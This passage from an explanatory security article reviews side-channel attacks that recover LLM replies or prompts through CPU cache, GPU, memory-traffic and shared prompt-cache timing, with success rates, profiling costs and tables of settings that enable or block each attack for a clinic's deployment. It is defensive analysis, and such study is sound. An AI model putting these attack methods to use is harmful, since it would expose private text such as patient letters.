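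Profiling so few tokens is enough because a small part of the vocabulary makes up most ordinary text. The researchers chose the most frequent tokens in a set of general conversations. These probably don't include a patient's surname or an unusual drug, so the success rate may overstate how well a quick profile recovers the most sensitive words.

The less conspicuous method takes about three hours and 7,650 ordinary questions, and it succeeds about 53% of the time. With 10,950 questions, the success rate rises to about 56%. Weiss and colleagues took these measurements only with Phi-3-mini and llama.cpp on one laptop. Llama 3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it may need more profiling.

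These times don't include training the reconstruction programs, which the attacker has to repeat for each new server process. Training for full replies takes up to four days, so if the clinic restarted its server every night, an attacker who wanted every day's full replies could need about four workstation GPUs training continuously. One could be enough for an attacker who wanted only the beginning of each letter.

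Ding and colleagues took up to 193 hours to collect their data, but can reuse it against everyone who runs the same model. SparLeak is an intermediate case because its attacker can use another GPU to run the 5,000 queries and 2,000 to 3,000 replies needed for training, but has to find the competing cache and TLB entries on the victim's GPU.

The profiling in Song and colleagues' attack takes little work, since the attacker only has to learn how a reply's length relates to the time it takes. They learned this from one victim process and applied it to a new one. But in their threat model the attacker has no access to the victim's service, and they don't explain how the attacker would know the true reply lengths. A real attacker could perhaps run the same model on similar hardware.

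### Newer hardware, added noise and a live agent

Weiss and colleagues' success rate for the first 32 tokens fell from 61.55% in controlled tests to 30.12% against a live OpenClaw agent on a desktop computer. They attribute the drop to irregular timing and to measurements that did not line up with the right tokens.

The profiling and training also took place on the live agent, so the drop can't be explained by outdated profiling or training. A rate of 30% is still far above the near-zero rate without cache information. But the live-agent test didn't cover full replies, so the rates of over 80% for full replies from Phi-3-mini apply only to controlled conditions.

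Newer hardware also reduced the success rate. On a 13th-generation Intel processor, the rate was 38.40% for Phi-3-mini and 31.97% for Llama 3, compared with 57.51% and 39.71% on the older laptop with the same software and type of text. The researchers point to prefetching, in which the processor disturbs the cache by loading data it expects a program to need. This was a controlled test, and nobody has measured the attack on a live agent with the newer processor. If the live agent reduced the rate by the same proportion on that processor, about 19% of attempts would succeed.

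In another test, Weiss and colleagues corrupted the sequence of symbols that their program derives from the cache. Each symbol had a 15% chance of being deleted, replaced or joined by a false one, so about five of the first 32 were affected. The success rate fell from 57.51% to about 30%. The share of reconstructions very close in meaning to the original fell further, from 41% to roughly 10%. Noise therefore destroys the details of a reply sooner than its general subject. An attacker might do better by training on corrupted sequences, because Weiss and colleagues had trained the program only on clean ones.

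There is less evidence of this kind for SparLeak. Chen and colleagues write that it keeps over 90% of its effectiveness under realistic noise and after changes to the model, but the evaluation in their main text doesn't include the measurements behind this claim. Until those measurements are available, it is safer to treat the published success rates as results for a fixed model on a fairly quiet GPU.

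### Fresh processes and a production server

Song and colleagues tested their attack on nine newly started victim processes, three for each of three models. It worked on six. In the other three, the attacker couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began. With only nine attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 93%.

The attack can fail when the attacker's normal read time drifts. On one machine it changed by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, more than the signal. The victim's requests also have to be at least a couple of seconds apart. When the model handled two at once, the attacker detected only two periods of activity in a series of 60 requests.

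The attack also fails on an idle server, unless the attacker puts extra load on the memory. In one test, adding this load raised the number of detected periods of activity from none to all 30. The attack therefore needs busy memory and a victim who sends one request at a time, conditions that "typical workload" would describe poorly.

Song and colleagues found no signal in a production system that combined vLLM with LMCache, software that moves KV cache entries to main memory. They measured how well the attacker could distinguish activity from idleness using AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was between 0.495 and 0.497 in four set-ups, including one with 48 simultaneous requests.

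The likely reason is that LMCache wrote data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, but the tests don't prove this. In an artificial test, continuous traffic at 50 GB per second scored 0.85. Short bursts at the same speed scored 0.54, but they also reduced the average traffic to 8 GB per second. Continuous traffic at that average scored 0.57, too close to 0.54 to show that bursts matter by themselves. The average volume may matter more, because the tests showed no leak below about 2 GB per second, although that figure comes from a single series of measurements.

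### Prompt-cache timing on a busy server

*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured how other customers' requests affect an attacker who times replies. The main tests ran an eight-billion-parameter model on a live vLLM server with one NVIDIA GB10 processor. Real users sent requests throughout, and automated clients called workers added more.

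The study measures the signal with Cohen's d, which compares the average time saved by a cache hit with the usual variation in waiting times:

d = (average wait without a hit − average wait with a hit) / spread of the waits

The difference in wait times between hits and misses, measured as Cohen's d, fell from 0.78 with no workers to 0.21 with two. If the waits follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen miss is slower than a randomly chosen hit about 71% of the time with no workers and 56% of the time with two. The study could not confirm any further change with four or eight workers.

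The cache still saved the server work, but the other requests made waiting times vary so much that the saving was hard to see. Sudden changes in the number of simultaneous requests predicted an unreliable signal better than the share of time the server was busy did. In a further test, the attacker's AUC was 0.650 without workers, 0.531 when workers' requests overlapped with about 61% of the attacker's measuring time, and 0.574 when the overlap was nearly complete, so the signal was weakest at a medium level of traffic. The pattern recurred when Abu Bakar alternated between traffic levels to reduce the effect of the time of day.

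An attacker can repeat the test and go with the majority of the results. If one test is right with probability p, the majority of k independent tests is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

Here, C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests from k. Without workers, p was 0.695, and nine tests gave the right answer 89.5% of the time. At the medium traffic level, p was 0.525, and nine tests gave the right answer only 56.2% of the time. Reaching 90% at that level would take roughly 650 tests. The attacker would have to clear their own guess from the cache before each test, which would make this impractical for most secrets.

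The signal was also lost on a two-GPU vLLM system, where d fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because SGLang was already sharing its hardware with the live vLLM service before the workers started.

These results seem to conflict with Sun and Xiao's, whose attacker was still highly accurate when other traffic used half of the server's capacity. But their attacker sent extra listener requests and did best with longer texts, for which a cache hit saves more work. Abu Bakar tested a simpler attacker, whose signal was already modest on the main server before the extra traffic began. Abu Bakar doesn't recommend contention as a defence, and an operator can't rely on it because an attacker can wait until traffic is low.

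### Changing one setting on the laptop

Suppose the doctor's laptop has a 2020 Intel processor with SMT on. Ollama runs an ordinary model with full attention, and the document converter can open the model file and reach Ollama's port. If results from Linux carry over to this laptop, three attacks in the comparison table are possible: the one by Gao and colleagues, the one by Weiss and colleagues, and a prompt-cache attack through the port. The others fail because the model has no experts or sparse attention and the laptop has a single GPU that isn't divided by MIG.

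Each row below changes one setting and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | What drops out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off SMT | Weiss and colleagues | Gao and colleagues; prompt cache |
| Copy the model into private memory | Gao and colleagues, if the system doesn't merge identical pages | Weiss and colleagues; prompt cache |
| Require a login that the converter can't get | Prompt cache; Weiss and colleagues, who can no longer profile | Gao and colleagues |
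| Restart the model server after every letter | Prompt cache; Weiss and colleagues, unless the attacker has time to profile the new process | Gao and colleagues |
| Switch to a mixture-of-experts model | Nothing | All three, and possibly Ding and colleagues |

A private copy of the model combined with a login would stop all three attacks, but no single change would. The login helps only if the converter can't read it from the notes application's settings. If the converter runs under the doctor's own Windows account, it can probably read both the login and the saved letters, so the clinic should move it to another account or a sandbox before changing the settings in the table.

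An owner can also create a condition that an attacker needs. For example, setting Ollama to keep the model loaded all day avoids a delay when the doctor starts a new letter, but it keeps the process running long enough for the attacker described by Weiss and colleagues to profile it.

### Changing one setting on the rented server

The clinic's rented server is less exposed. Its virtual machine has four whole GPUs, all the model's data fits in their memory, and only the clinic's staff can send prompts. If the provider doesn't merge memory pages between customers or split a core between them, a neighbour can't carry out any attack in the comparison table. It is therefore more useful to ask which changes would make one possible.

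| Change | What a neighbour might then learn | What else the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep part of the model in main memory | The length of replies, as in Song and colleagues' attack | A GPU on the same memory controller, steady traffic above about 2 GB per second, and gaps between requests |
| Rent part of a GPU divided by MIG | The number of tokens in a reply, as in Gu and colleagues' attack | An H100 or H200 that handles one request at a time |
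| Share a GPU through time-slicing | Facts about prompts and the text of replies, through SparLeak | Sparse attention and a fixed, public system prompt |
| Let another customer use the same core | Parts of replies, as in Weiss and colleagues' attack | Shared library pages and a way to send prompts to the clinic's model |
| Move to a hosted service with one cache for all customers | Whether someone recently sent a particular text | A request that reaches the right server before it deletes the entry |

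Moving to the hosted service is the only step that makes an attack possible without further changes to how the clinic's model runs. After that move, a stranger needs only an account and a good guess. Time-slicing alone doesn't expose a full-attention model to SparLeak, but it could allow bit-flip attacks on vulnerable cards.

If the clinic moves part of the model to main memory, its exposure will vary during the day. If six doctors drafted letters at once, their requests would overlap and Song and colleagues' attacker would struggle to separate them. One doctor working alone in the evening would leave clear gaps between requests, and the attacker could generate the memory load that the attack needs. The clinic should therefore assess this risk for the hours when the fewest doctors are using the model.
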